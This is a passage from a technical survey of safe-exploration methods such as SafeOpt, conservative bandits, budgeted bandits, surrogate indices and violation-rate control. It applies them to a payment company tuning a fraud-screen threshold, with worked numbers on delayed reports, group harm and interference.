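The prediction is centred on ρ_m × f(θ) instead of f(θ). This doesn't affect the search for the highest reward, because multiplying every reward by 0.4 leaves the best setting unchanged. But the harm limit is fixed, so with ρ_m = 0.4, a harm of 4.0 is predicted as 1.6 and passes even though it exceeds the limit.

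In principle, the same inequality could provide a safe bound:

g(θ) ≤ (μ(θ) + ν × σ(θ)) / ρ_m

This repeats the division by w(s), so the company would need a reliable lower bound on ρ_m. It would also have to wait longer, because ν contains an extra term for the last m trials, which widens the interval. Verma and colleagues don't take this step. Their guarantees cover regret, which is the total reward lost compared with always running the best setting, and their method doesn't ensure that each trial stays within a harm limit.

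The method was tested on tuning machine-learning models, including one for diabetes diagnosis, with simulated delays that averaged ten trials. It found better settings than methods that ignored pending results or filled them in with the model's own prediction.

Nobody seems to have published a safe-set method that accepts delayed or partial results and still guarantees that every trial is safe. The closest guarantees cover totals or long-run averages.

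Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Prudent-Banker*, start from a trusted baseline policy and mix in a learning policy. They increase the learning policy's share only when the results so far show that the baseline is clearly worse. Losses that have happened but are not yet visible form a "hidden debt", so the evidence has to exceed an extra slack:

slack = (√(8 × total delay + 1) − 1) / q

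Here q is the smallest probability that the baseline gives to any action. The total expected loss then exceeds the baseline's by an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the total delay. But a single trial may still do a lot of harm. The baseline must also take each action some of the time, which a fixed threshold doesn't do.

The method is also unsuited to a short series of trials. With 50 weekly trials, a 12-week delay for each and q = 0.05, the slack is about 1,370. Each trial's loss is at most 1 on the paper's scale, so the two policies' total losses can differ by at most 50, far less than the slack.

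Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, analyse a simpler rule that adjusts a cut-off whenever a result arrives, making it more cautious if the loss was above the target and less cautious if it was below. After T rounds, the average loss differs from the target by at most:

B / (ηT) + (d_max + 1) / T

B is the range of the scores, η is the size of the adjustments and d_max is the longest delay in rounds. The bound holds however the data change, which is useful when fraudsters adapt. With daily rounds and a delay of 84 days, however, the second term alone takes 8,500 days, about 23 years, to fall to one percentage point. This is a worst case, but results in a single month could still be disastrous even if the long-run average were exactly on target.

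Wang and Simeone also consider a hospital that can follow up only a few patients at a time. In their new method, the hospital chooses at random whom to follow and weights each result by one over its probability of being observed, much like the random checks described earlier. This makes up for missing outcomes on average, but it doesn't make any outcome arrive sooner.

### Predicting late harm from early signals

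The company might instead find an early sign of late fraud, such as a cardholder querying a payment within three days. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang developed the surrogate index to combine such signals into a prediction of a long-term outcome. Let Y be 1 if a payment eventually proves fraudulent and 0 otherwise, S the early signals, and X what the company knew beforehand, such as the type of merchant. The index is:

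μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

The company learns μ from old payments with complete outcomes, then averages it over the payments in a new trial. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three conditions under which this gives the right answer:

- Given X, the choice of setting is unrelated to what would happen to a payment at each setting, as in a randomized experiment.
- Once S and X are known, the setting gives no further information about Y.
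- The relationship between S, X and Y is the same in the old data and the new trial.

The second condition, called surrogacy, is the hardest for a looser fraud screen to meet. Suppose that in the old records 60% of queried payments and 0.9% of the others proved fraudulent. In a trial at θ = 0.46, cardholders query 1.5% of payments. Leaving aside the few blocked payments, the predicted harm is:

0.015 × 60 + 0.985 × 0.9 = 1.79

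Suppose the looser screen attracts thieves who choose cards with inattentive owners, so that 1.3% of the payments without a query are fraudulent. The harm is then 2.18, above the limit, although the early signals look the same. The old records, with their selective labels, can't reveal this problem.

Surrogacy can fail even when the early signals carry the whole effect of a change. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that an unobserved cause may influence both the early and the late outcome, distorting the relationship between them in the old data. In the worst case, known as the surrogate paradox, the early measure improves while the long-term outcome gets worse.

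Tests on real products are more encouraging. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of Netflix data with effects measured on day 63. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. But recall was only 79% and 65% for the changes that the day-63 results would have led Netflix to launch. That miss rate is tolerable when looking for useful features, but would not be in a safety check for harm.

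*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) checked an index against actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month of data, the two gave indistinguishable estimates of the treatment's effect. But a policy that maximized revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo, so early revenue was a poor substitute for the index.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run, but they named exceptions, including changes to content quality. When Facebook removed some quality terms, such as the one against clickbait, from its ranking for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

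Several of their other findings make it harder to certify a limit this way. Confidence intervals from a surrogate index are often too narrow, because they leave out errors in the assumptions. Platforms usually end harmful experiments early, so they have less long-term evidence about harmful changes than about good ones. An index also tends to work only for the kind of change it was built from, and it can become unreliable when people optimize it. One participant gave the example of a team that raises engagement on day 7 by sending a notification every seven days.

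An early signal is safest when used only to tighten the threshold. If cardholder queries jump in the first three days, the company can lower θ immediately, though a false alarm would mean losing some honest payments. If queries stay low, it should wait for complete or properly corrected fraud reports before loosening θ.

### Google's study of advertising

Some harm is slow because people take time to change their behaviour, and in these cases there is no backlog of reports to correct for. For example, Google's search advertising team studied how people who see poor advertisements may learn to ignore advertisements in general, which the team calls ads blindness. An ordinary experiment of a week or two can end before users have had time to react, and so show that more advertisements bring in more money.

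In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe experiments that randomly divided browser cookies, which stand in for users, between the normal system and a changed one, usually for about three months. Comparing the groups during that time mixes the immediate effect of seeing different advertisements with the slower change in users' habits. Seasonal changes and other updates to the system can easily swamp the slower effect.

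The team therefore added a post-period, in which both groups see the same advertisements again. Any remaining difference in behavior must come from what they saw earlier. The team also used a similar pre-period to check that the groups behaved alike at the start.

A post-period gives no results until the treatment ends, so the team also ran a second experiment alongside the first. Each day, they applied the changed system to a new random selection of cookies from a large pool that otherwise received the normal system. Both groups received the same treatment on a given day, but only the group in the first experiment had received it for weeks. If the long-exposed group clicks on 9.5 of every 100 advertisements and the new group clicks on 10, long exposure has reduced clicking by 5%.

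The team tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements. Users' willingness to click moved towards a new level in each case, roughly along an exponential curve with the same rate:

change after t days = final change × (1 − exp(−λt))

If 40% of the change appears within 30 days, 78% appears within 90 days on this curve. A company that knew the rate λ could scale up an early measurement, just as the payment company divides by w(s). But the rate may not apply to other services. Sigerson and colleagues cite a study at the music service Pandora in which the effects of increased advertising could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

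The team used results from these experiments to build a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measures of advertisement quality. In *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), Hohnhold and O'Brien name relevance and the quality of the page the advertisement links to as the main measures. The model predicted the effects of a fairly large class of changes, although the effects of changes to the page's design were harder to predict. The team preferred simple, interpretable models because it had few studies to learn from.

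Google used the findings in two decisions. In 2011, it changed the auction that ranks search ads to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which the researchers say was good for both users and the business. This is Google's own account, but the company acted on the findings at some apparent short-term cost.

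The design could help with thresholds too. A hospital that lowers the cut-off for an alarm might catch more emergencies in the first week, until nurses start ignoring the extra alarms. It could give some wards the lower cut-off for three months, then use the same cut-off in all wards and compare how quickly staff respond. This would measure alarm fatigue only after patients in those wards had been exposed to it, so the hospital would have to set a limit on response times in advance and stop the trial if a ward exceeded it.

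## Harm that adds up over many trials

A harm limit applies to one trial at a time. At 50,000 payments a week, a setting with a harm of 1.9 per 100 lets through 950 frauds a week, and one with a harm of 1.0 lets through 500. Both settings stay under the limit of 2.0 in every trial, but over 26 weeks the first lets through 24,700 frauds and the second 13,000, a difference of 11,700.

Safe-set methods tend to produce the higher fraud total, because the best permitted setting for a fraud screen is usually the one closest to the limit. The extra honest payments may be worth the extra fraud, but SafeOpt does not compare the two totals. It only guarantees that the fraud total will not exceed 26 × 1,000 = 26,000.

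### Staying close to a baseline

One way to control the total is to compare it with what the old setting would have produced. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company called Zonlex that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to be more than 10% below its usual revenue at any point. They require that total reward never fall below a fraction 1 − α of the baseline's total. For harm, with g_0 as the harm of the baseline setting, the same idea becomes:

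g(θ_1) + … + g(θ_t) ≤ (1 + α) × t × g_0, for every t

Suppose the payment company's baseline is θ = 0.30, with a harm of 1.2 (600 frauds a week), and α = 0.1. The company may then average up to 660 frauds a week. Each week at 0.30 is 60 frauds under that limit, so the company can exceed the limit by that many in a later, riskier trial.

Wu and colleagues' method, Conservative UCB, uses an ordinary bandit algorithm to choose a candidate option. It runs that option only if the total reward would stay above the required minimum even if the option were as bad as is consistent with the data so far. Otherwise it runs the baseline, which increases the margin above that minimum.

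This lets a company try a setting without assuming that harm changes smoothly. In the earlier example, the company's records showed that harm at θ = 0.35 could be as high as 4.2, or 2,100 frauds a week. That is 1,440 more than the weekly allowance, so the company could try 0.35 after 24 weeks at 0.30, as long as the mix of payments didn't change. If the trial let through only 700 frauds, it would use up about 40 of the 1,440 in unused allowance, plus a margin for chance.

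The constraint slows learning. Wu and colleagues prove that it adds a loss of reward roughly proportional to 1/α, so halving the tolerance α roughly doubles that loss. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. If the baseline's performance is unknown, the method can estimate it as it runs, with little further loss. In simulations with one good alternative and three poor ones, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as an unconstrained algorithm. Another method gained an advantage by exploring early, but it satisfied the constraint only at the end.

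The weakness of this constraint is that it allows severe harm in one period if harm was low enough in earlier ones. After a year at 0.30, the company would have built up a margin of 3,120 frauds. It could then have a week with 3,780 frauds, a harm of about 7.6 per 100, and still satisfy the constraint.

The constraint also usually applies to expected totals. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that an algorithm can satisfy this kind of constraint and still perform poorly in practice, and that allowing for chance would require a slack that grows with √t. If frauds arrive independently, chance moves the company's 26-week total by about 125. If they arrive in batches of 20, chance moves it by about 560, more than a third of the 1,560 extra frauds that the rule allows. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) therefore applies the constraint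 to the rewards that actually occur.

Returning to the baseline may not rebuild the savings immediately either, because in reinforcement learning, past actions can change the conditions the baseline then operates in. For example, fraudsters who discovered a loose screen might keep sending payments for weeks after the company tightened it.

### A limit at every stage

Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, don't allow any saving. They assume that the expected reward is a weighted sum of an option's features, with unknown weights, and that the learner knows a baseline option with expected reward of at least b_0. The learner chooses a floor b below b_0, and every stage t must satisfy:

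P(expected reward at stage t ≥ b) ≥ 1 − δ

The gap b_0 − b is an "exploration budget" for each stage, and the unused part doesn't carry over to later stages. The algorithm starts by mixing the baseline with a random option, using little enough of the random option to stay above the floor. As it learns the weights, it finds better safe options to start from, and it runs the option that looks best whenever a lower confidence bound shows that it is safe. The total shortfall from the best option grows only slightly faster than √T.

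The payment company's gap is 0.8, the difference between its baseline harm of 1.2 and the limit of 2.0. A quiet year doesn't widen that gap, so the week with 3,780 frauds would never be allowed.

Khezeli and Bitar show that a limit at every stage also implies a conservative constraint on the total. If no week is more than 10% worse than the baseline, the total can't be more than 10% worse. But δ applies to each stage separately here, so the company has to divide the failure probability it allows for the whole series among the stages.

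The reverse doesn't hold, as the week with 3,780 frauds shows. A stagewise limit controls the total tightly only if the limit is close to the baseline. The payment company's limit is 67% above its baseline, so its total could also be up to 67% above the baseline total.

Which version is better depends partly on whether earlier savings can make up for later harm. Zonlex can use money it earned last month to cover a bad day's losses, but a patient who receives a harmful treatment gains nothing from the good results of earlier patients. Khezeli and Bitar use clinical trials as their main example, and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) likewise applies the baseline constraint in every round.

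### A fixed harm budget

The company could also fix its harm budget B, the limit on total harm, in advance.

*Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) studies learning with limited resources, such as a shop's stock or an advertiser's money. Each action earns a reward and uses some of each resource. The process stops when total use of any resource exceeds its budget. Permitted fraud can be treated as a resource with budget B.

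Suppose the company allows 20,000 frauds over 26 weeks. At a harm of 1.9, it would reach 19,950 in 21 weeks and exceed the limit in the 22nd. The best plan therefore depends on how much of the allowance is left as well as on each setting's weekly results.

With several budgets, switching between settings can be much better than keeping one. In an example from the paper, each action uses up a different resource, so alternating among ten actions earns ten times as much as repeating one and leaving the other resources unused. The payment company might similarly switch between a setting that uses up its fraud budget and one that uses up its reviewers' hours. If it had only a fraud budget and its score ranked payments well, a single setting in between would do at least as well as switching.

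Badanidiyuru and colleagues prove that, for m possible actions, the expected shortfall from the best total reward, OPT, is at most of the order of:

√(m × OPT) + OPT × √(m / B)

If the company treats each payment as a round and has 71 candidate settings, √(m/B) is about 0.06, so the second term is about 6% of the best possible reward, before constants and logarithmic factors. A budget a quarter as large would double that share, because each experiment would use a larger fraction of the budget.

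The guarantee assumes that conditions stay the same and that the learner sees each result immediately. Fraud reports arrive late, so a company that counts only reported frauds against the budget could use it all up before it notices.

### Limits on the average

A budget of c × T is a limit on the average. Zhou and Ji (2022), in *On Kernelized Multi-Armed Bandits with Constraints*, combine such a limit with the same kind of model as SafeOpt. Their example is a cloud computing service that may exceed its target response time on up to 5% of jobs. They measure the total violation as:

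V(T) = max(0, [g(θ_1) − c] + … + [g(θ_T) − c])

Their algorithm puts a price φ on harm. It runs the setting with the highest estimated reward minus φ times the estimated harm, then adjusts the price:

new φ = φ + step size × (estimated harm − c)

The algorithm raises the penalty on harm after a harmful trial and lowers it after a mild one, keeping it between zero and a fixed maximum. With a step size of 5, an estimated harm of 2.4 would raise the penalty by 2.

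The method needs no seed setting. It only assumes that some mixture of settings has an average harm strictly below the limit, and the company needn't know which. Zhou and Ji prove that the total violation grows more slowly than the number of trials, and that a stricter version can keep it bounded or even at zero. But the penalty on harm starts at zero, so harm plays no part in choosing the first setting, which could be the loosest screen possible.

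A signed sum such as V(T) also lets mild trials cancel out harmful ones. *Rectified Pessimistic-Optimistic Learning for Stochastic Continuum-armed Bandit with Constraints* (Guo, Zhu and Liu, 2022) gives an example with 1,000 rounds in which the harm alternates between 1 below the limit and 1 above it. The running sum never exceeds zero, yet half of the rounds break the limit.

They therefore count only the excess:

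V⁺(T) = max(0, g(θ_1) − c) + … + max(0, g(θ_T) − c)

If the payment company alternated between harms of 1.0 and 3.0 for 26 weeks, V(T) would be zero. V⁺(T) would be 13, which corresponds to 6,500 frauds above the limit.

The algorithm by Guo and colleagues also uses a penalty weight, but its weight never falls. The weight rises after every measured violation, and its minimum rises with √t even without violations. A setting gets no credit for being far below the limit, so low harm early on can't offset excess harm later.

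The bound on V⁺(T) grows roughly with √T for smooth functions, so four times as many trials could cause about twice as much total excess harm, even though the average excess per trial falls. The guarantee also allows for late results, but if only 40% arrive within the chosen waiting time, the bound is at least 2.5 times as large. This method doesn't need a safe seed either, so it can't rule out a very harmful first trial.

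### Controlling the share of unsafe trials

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, limit how many trials break the limit. Let err_t be 1 if trial t breaks it and 0 otherwise. If v is the highest acceptable violation rate, the aim is:

(err_1 + … + err_T) / T ≤ v

Their method, SAFE-BOCP, is SafeOpt with a multiplier β that changes according to the results. It keeps a running caution level A, which the paper calls the excess violation rate:

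A_{t+1} = A_t + η × (err_t − v*)

Here η is the size of the adjustments, and v* is a target slightly stricter than v in the examples below:

v* = (T × v − 1 − 1/η + A_1/η) / (T − 1)

To calculate the multiplier β, the method first clips A to the range [0, 1]. It then chooses β so that the share of a normal distribution within β standard deviations of the mean equals the clipped value. For example, A = 0.95 gives β = 1.96. If A is 1 or more, β is infinite and the method permits only the seed set.

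Suppose the company plans 52 weekly trials with v = 0.1, η = 2 and a starting caution level of 0.95. Then v* is about 0.082. A violation raises A by 1.84, and a safe trial lowers it by 0.16.

| What has happened | Caution level A | Multiplier β |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.95 | 1.96 |
| One safe week | 0.79 | 1.24 |
| Three safe weeks | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Six safe weeks | −0.03 | 0 |
| A violation in the first week | 2.79 | Infinite |

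After a violation in the first week, the company has to spend 11 weeks at the seed setting before it can explore again.

The safety proof uses this forced return. Whenever A reaches 1, the next trial uses a seed setting, which is safe by assumption, so A falls. A can therefore never rise above 1 + η × (1 − v*). Since every violation raises A by a fixed amount, this bound also limits the number of violations. In the example, the limit is 5.2, so at most five violations can occur in the year.

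The proof doesn't require a norm bound, a Lipschitz constant or a correct kernel. It still holds if the harm function changes over time, provided that the seed setting stays safe. The earlier argument that some assumption is unavoidable applied to methods that must keep every trial safe, so it doesn't contradict this guarantee.

The company must know whether each trial exceeded the limit. If the measurements are noisy, Zhang and colleagues also count a trial as a violation when its measured harm is too close to the limit. This guarantees that the violation rate is at most v with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05 and 52 trials, the chance of missing a violation because of noise must be at most about 0.1% in each trial. If the weekly harm has a standard deviation of 0.06, the company should count every measurement above about 1.81 as a violation.

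This requires a reliable limit on how often large errors occur. Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating it from samples of the noise, but their formula needs many samples when the probability is small. The company would need about 1.5 million to be 95% confident in a 0.1% limit. Late reports are also a problem, because if the company learns of a violation only after 12 weeks, it could run a dozen more trials before β rises.

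### What the simulations showed

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on an artificial problem with one parameter, averaging over 1,000 runs. In one test, the model's length scale was three times too long, so the model assumed a much smoother function than the true one. SAFE-BOCP's violation rate stayed below the permitted 30% throughout the 50 trials. The rate for SafeOpt, which is designed to allow no violations, exceeded 30% for a long stretch. SAFE-BOCP reached 97.5% of the best possible reward after 20 trials, and SafeOpt reached 94.5% after 25.

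SafeOpt had no violations when it had the correct kernel and a high enough norm bound. After 20 trials, it reached about 83% of the best reward, while SAFE-BOCP reached 84.5% with a permitted violation rate of 10%, so allowing violations gained little in that case. SAFE-BOCP is more useful when nobody knows whether the model is right, which is common, but 10% is a high rate to permit if each violation harms people's finances or health.

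In tests with noisy measurements, SAFE-BOCP met its target whether its kernel was right or wrong. With the wrong kernel, SafeOpt met the same target only when the noise was large, because it then used wider intervals.

### Bunched and severe violations

SAFE-BOCP has no lower limit on A, so A can keep falling even after β reaches its minimum of zero. Later violations must then offset this decrease before the method becomes more cautious. In the 52-week example, A would be about −6.4 after 45 safe weeks, and the method could then allow five violations in a row before it forced a return to the seed setting. The year's violation rate would be 9.6%, within the 10% target.

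The early loosening is also questionable. In the Gaussian process example, the upper bound on harm at 0.35 was about 2.34 with β = 1.96. With β = 0.61, it would be 1.71, even if the model's mean and standard deviation at 0.35 had not changed. A few safe weeks at 0.30 could therefore allow a trial at 0.35 without providing any evidence that 0.35 is safe.

A violation rate also ignores severity, since a harm of 2.05 counts the same as a harm of 10. These three 26-week schedules show what each rule can miss:

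| Weekly harm | Total frauds | Most frauds in a week | Average harm | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 every week | 24,700 | 950 | 1.90 | 0% |
| 1.0 and 3.0 in turn | 26,000 | 1,500 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 1.0 for 24 weeks, then 10.0 for two | 22,000 | 5,000 | 1.69 | 7.7% |

The schedule that ends with two terrible weeks has the lowest total and would pass limits of 2.0 on the average and 10% on the violation rate. The alternating schedule also passes the limit on the average.

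### Safety compared with an unobserved policy

Sometimes the limit itself depends on something nobody observes. A new drug might be acceptable if patients do about as well as they would have done on the standard treatment, but a patient who takes the new drug doesn't reveal that other outcome. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* extends SAFE-BOCP to this case. If Y is an outcome for which higher is better, the requirement is:

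Y(new treatment) ≥ Y(standard treatment) − ω

The tolerance ω is how much worse the new treatment may be. The method uses past data from the standard treatment to train a predictor, but keeps some patients aside to see how far its predictions are from their actual outcomes. It then adds a margin to each prediction to get an upper bound U:

P(Y(standard treatment) ≤ U) ≥ 1 − ε

Suppose a patient's blood pressure falls by 12 points on a new drug, and the predicted fall on the standard drug is 10. If the margin is 4, then U = 14. With ω = 1, the method counts this result as a violation, because 12 is below 14 − 1. With ω = 3, the method counts the same result as safe. If the patient gets the standard drug, the requirement is met automatically.

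The upper bound will sometimes be too low and hide a real violation. The method therefore aims for a stricter violation rate:

v′ = (v − ε) / (1 − ε)

If v is 5% and ε is 1%, then v′ is about 4%. With four such estimates in the constraint, v′ falls to about 1%, which leaves very little room for exploration.

The past data should resemble the new cases. If the study moves to a hospital with older patients, the method gives more weight to older patients in the past data. If the population changes gradually, the method gives more weight to recent cases and uses the standard treatment at every other step to collect fresh data.

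The experiments used a simulated chemical reaction and stored film ratings, so the researchers could check the standard policy's outcome. In the chemical task, the method searched for a temperature and acidity that gave a high yield, while a related quality measure had to stay close to that of the standard policy. In the film task, it tried to recommend less popular films that users would rate almost as highly as the usual hits. The permitted violation rate was 10%, ε was 1%, and each result came from ten runs.

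The method kept apparent violations below 10%, and only a few of them were real. A version given the true outcome of the standard policy came closer to 10%, because it didn't need a margin. Ordinary Bayesian optimization far exceeded the limit. As the researchers raised ω, the method returned to the standard policy less often and found better settings.

Further tests on artificial data showed that poor predictions made the method more cautious but not less safe, while wrong weights made it unsafe. The worst case was an early, sudden population change that the method did not account for.

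The film test is fairly easy, since it used only five users who had rated all its films. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* also presents its theorem as a guarantee that each trial is safe with probability at least 1 − v, but the result it relies on limits only the share of violations over the whole run. A particular trial could still be very likely to be unsafe. The paper says that controlling the violation rate isn't enough for most high-risk uses, including medicine.

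A payment company that loosens its screen often doesn't need such an estimate. At θ = 0.35, it still approves every payment it would have approved at 0.30, so it can use complete fraud reports to work out how much fraud the old setting would have let through that week. It can't make the same comparison after tightening the screen, because of selective labels: it doesn't learn whether the payments it now blocks were fraudulent. Even after loosening, the comparison leaves out any change in fraudsters' behaviour caused by the new setting.

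### Combining a limit with a budget

A company that cares about both bad weeks and the total can use a hard limit on each trial together with a harm budget. In a 26-week series, with 500 groups of 100 payments each week, it would run θ in week t only if θ passes both tests:

u(θ) ≤ c

H + 500 × u(θ) + 500 × (26 − t) × u(0.30) ≤ B

H is the number of frauds already counted against the budget. The last term on the left reserves enough of the budget to run the seed setting for the remaining weeks. Without this reserve, the company could use up the budget early and then have to block every payment.

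Badanidiyuru and colleagues mention a similar variant of their rule that allows only actions that can't exceed a budget in the current round. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) recommends choosing such actions, if possible, when a budget is nearly used up.

Suppose B is 20,000 and the upper bound at 0.30 is 1.28, or 640 frauds a week. The seed setting would use at most 16,640 over the 26 weeks, which leaves 3,360 for exploration. If all the upper bounds are correct, the rules allow at most these expected numbers of frauds:

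| Rule | In one week | In 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 2.0 on each trial | 1,000 | 26,000 |
| Budget of 20,000 with a reserve | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Both | 1,000 | 20,000 |

A week at the limit can have up to 360 more frauds than a week at the seed setting, so the company's allowance for extra frauds covers nine such weeks. The company should count each trial at its upper bound until all the reports are in, then use the actual number. If a week counted as 1,000 frauds turns out to have had 900, the company can add 100 back to the allowance for later trials.

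The nine weeks could still come one after another. To spread them out, the company could add a smaller budget for any four consecutive weeks. A budget of 3,300 would allow at most two weeks at the limit in any four, because a third would bring the charge to 3,640.

The limit on each trial still depends on the assumptions behind u(θ). Suppose the first exploratory week has an upper bound of 2.0 but a true harm of 6.0, and the company lets through 3,000 frauds. After counting them, it has only 1,000 of the 3,360 left for exploration, enough for two more weeks at the limit. The budget can't undo the harm from the bad week, and if reports arrive late, the company might start several more like it before it finds out.

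For stronger protection, the company could count the worst-case harm of each untried setting against the budget. In the conservative example, a week at 0.35 might let through 2,100 frauds, which is 1,460 more than a week at the seed setting, so the budget could cover two such trials at once. But the hard limit of 2.0 would still rule them out until the company had evidence that the harm at 0.35 was lower.

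## Harm to groups and to the population as a whole

Neither a limit on each trial nor a harm budget takes account of who suffers the fraud. Suppose 10% of the payment company's customers suffer 6 frauds per 100 payments and the other 90% suffer 1. The average is:

0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5

This is within the limit of 2.0, but one customer in ten faces three times that limit. If all customers pay equally often, this group suffers 300 of the week's 750 frauds.

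A limit on the average protects small groups least. If nobody else suffered any fraud, a group that makes 10% of the payments could suffer 20 frauds per 100 payments before the average reached 2.0 per 100. If the group made only 2% of the payments, every one of its payments could be an approved fraud without the average exceeding 2.0.

### One limit for each group

The company can give each group k its own harm function:

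g_k(θ) = 100 × P_θ(score below θ and payment fraudulent, given that the payment comes from group k)

The method then permits a setting only if u_k(θ) ≤ c for every group. Berkenkamp and colleagues used the same rule for several kinds of harm. Applying it to groups amounts to redefining g(θ) as the harm to the worst-off group, so a safe-set method can handle this problem completely. The company needs to know which group each payment belongs to and to have enough labels from each group.

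With a shared threshold, the worst-off group determines how far the company can loosen its screen. Sometimes no shared threshold works. For example, limiting fraud in one group may require θ below 0.40, while avoiding too many refusals of honest customers in another may require θ above 0.45. The company could set a separate threshold for each group, but this may face legal challenges, as Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) point out in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. A more accurate score might also solve the problem.

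Group averages can also hide harm. Suppose older customers in the north and younger customers in the south suffer 3.0 frauds per 100, and the other two combinations of age and region suffer 0.5. If all four combinations are equally large, older customers, younger customers, northerners and southerners each average 1.75. Each average is within the limit, but half of all customers face a rate well above it.

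### What small groups cost in data

Suppose that every group has a harm of 1.2 at some setting, and that one week's results happen to match this rate exactly. The upper bound then depends on the size of the group:

| Payments from the group each week | Frauds | 95% upper bound after one week | Weeks needed for a margin of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (everyone) | 600 | 1.28 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 60 | 1.49 | 10 |
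| 500 | 6 | 2.4 | 100 |

For the group with 500 payments, the company can't certify the setting after one week, even though the true harm is far below the limit. Severe harm is much easier to establish. If a group of 5,000 payments has 300 frauds, the lower bound on its harm is about 5.4, so one week is enough to show that the harm exceeds the limit.

A Gaussian process could share evidence between groups by assuming that similar groups suffer similar harm. This narrows the bounds for small groups, but the assumption is false for groups that do much worse than the rest, which are the ones the company should worry about.

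### Testing many groups

Whether the company has to correct for the number of groups depends on how it sets its thresholds. If all groups share one threshold, it doesn't need to correct when it tests a single setting. An unsafe setting breaks the limit for at least one group, and the company can certify it only if that group's test wrongly passes it, which has a chance of at most δ. Adding groups can't raise this chance, because the setting then has more tests to pass. The same argument works when the company starts at the strictest setting and tests looser ones in order, provided that loosening the threshold never reduces harm in any group.

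If the company sets a separate threshold for each group, it has to divide δ by the number of groups, as it did for its 40 merchants. With 12 groups, its margins widen by about 60%, so it needs about 2.6 times as many payments from each group to return the margins to their original width.

For 100 groups, the correction roughly quadruples the data needed, but the size of the groups matters far more. If 50,000 weekly payments split equally among 100 groups, each group has 500 a week, so a margin of 0.08 takes 100 weeks without the correction and about 400 with it.

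The company might also search its records for groups whose harm already exceeds the limit. If it checks 100 groups whose harm is right at the limit, about five will appear to exceed it by chance. Dividing δ by 100 would remove most of these false alarms, but the company would take longer to notice real harm. When an alarm leads only to a stricter screen for a few weeks, it may be better to accept some false alarms.

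### When a small trial misleads about a full rollout

The company might try a setting on a small random sample of payments to limit the damage if the setting is bad. The result can be misleading if one person's treatment changes another's outcome, which is called interference.

Tightening a fraud screen for one group of merchants can move fraud to another. Suppose 300 frauds a week get through at each of two equal groups. The company tightens the screen for one group, where fraud falls to 200, but 80 of the missing frauds move to the other group. Total fraud falls from 600 to 580, or about 3%, but comparing the two groups (200 against 380) suggests a 47% reduction. If the company then tightens the screen everywhere, thieves may give up or go to a competitor, and the trial gives no evidence about which.

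Shared staff cause interference even when nobody changes their behaviour. In the earlier example, reviewers who can check 1,000 flagged payments a week miss 300 frauds at θ = 0.80 and 490 at θ = 0.70, where the limit is 400. Suppose the company first tries 0.70 on a random share of payments and leaves the rest at 0.80:

| Share of payments at 0.70 | Frauds missed in the trial group, scaled up to all payments | Frauds missed in the whole system |
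|---|---|---|
| 5% | 210 | 318 |
| 25% | 304 | 376 |
| 50% | 387 | 427 |
| 100% | 490 | 490 |

In the 5% trial, the new setting looks much better than the old one. The trial group gets extra flags with almost no harm to itself, because the delays fall mostly on everyone else. The scaled-up figure stays below 400 even when half of all payments are in the trial, although the whole system is over the limit by then.

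Markets create the same problem. If a rental site raises the price of some listings in a trial, guests may book listings in the comparison group instead. Those extra bookings make the effect of the increase look larger than it would be if every listing cost more.

Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, measured this bias in a pricing experiment on Airbnb. They randomly assigned listings to one of two versions of the experiment, run side by side. One version randomized individual listings, and the other randomized clusters of similar listings, so that close competitors usually got the same treatment. The difference between the two results gives a lower bound on the bias from interference, since listings in different clusters can still compete. In an earlier preprint of the study, they attributed 32.60%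 of the estimate from the individual version to interference. A bias of this size could easily change whether a setting near the harm limit passes.

### Trials on whole regions or whole weeks

To deal with interference, the company can run each setting on a whole unit and count all the harm there. A unit might be a region, a cluster of merchants with the same customers, or the entire system for a week. The harm function becomes:

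g(θ) = 100 × (expected frauds in the unit when all of it runs θ) / (expected payments in the unit)

With this definition, a safe-set method can account for interference within the unit. The weekly trials in the payment example already work this way, because all 50,000 payments go through the same screen. But a bad setting then affects every customer. At a harm of 4.0, a week-long trial on everyone lets through 2,000 frauds, while a trial in one of 20 equal regions lets through 100.

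The regional trial yields much less information, however, because payments in the same region tend to share good and bad weeks. If ρ is the correlation between two payments in the same region and m is the number of payments per region, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With m = 2,500 and ρ = 0.002, this factor is about 6. At a harm of 1.2, the margin would be about 0.20 with data from all 20 regions and 0.88 with data from one. The upper bound from a single region would therefore be 2.08, too high to certify the setting. The company also can't estimate ρ from one region, so it needs past records from several.

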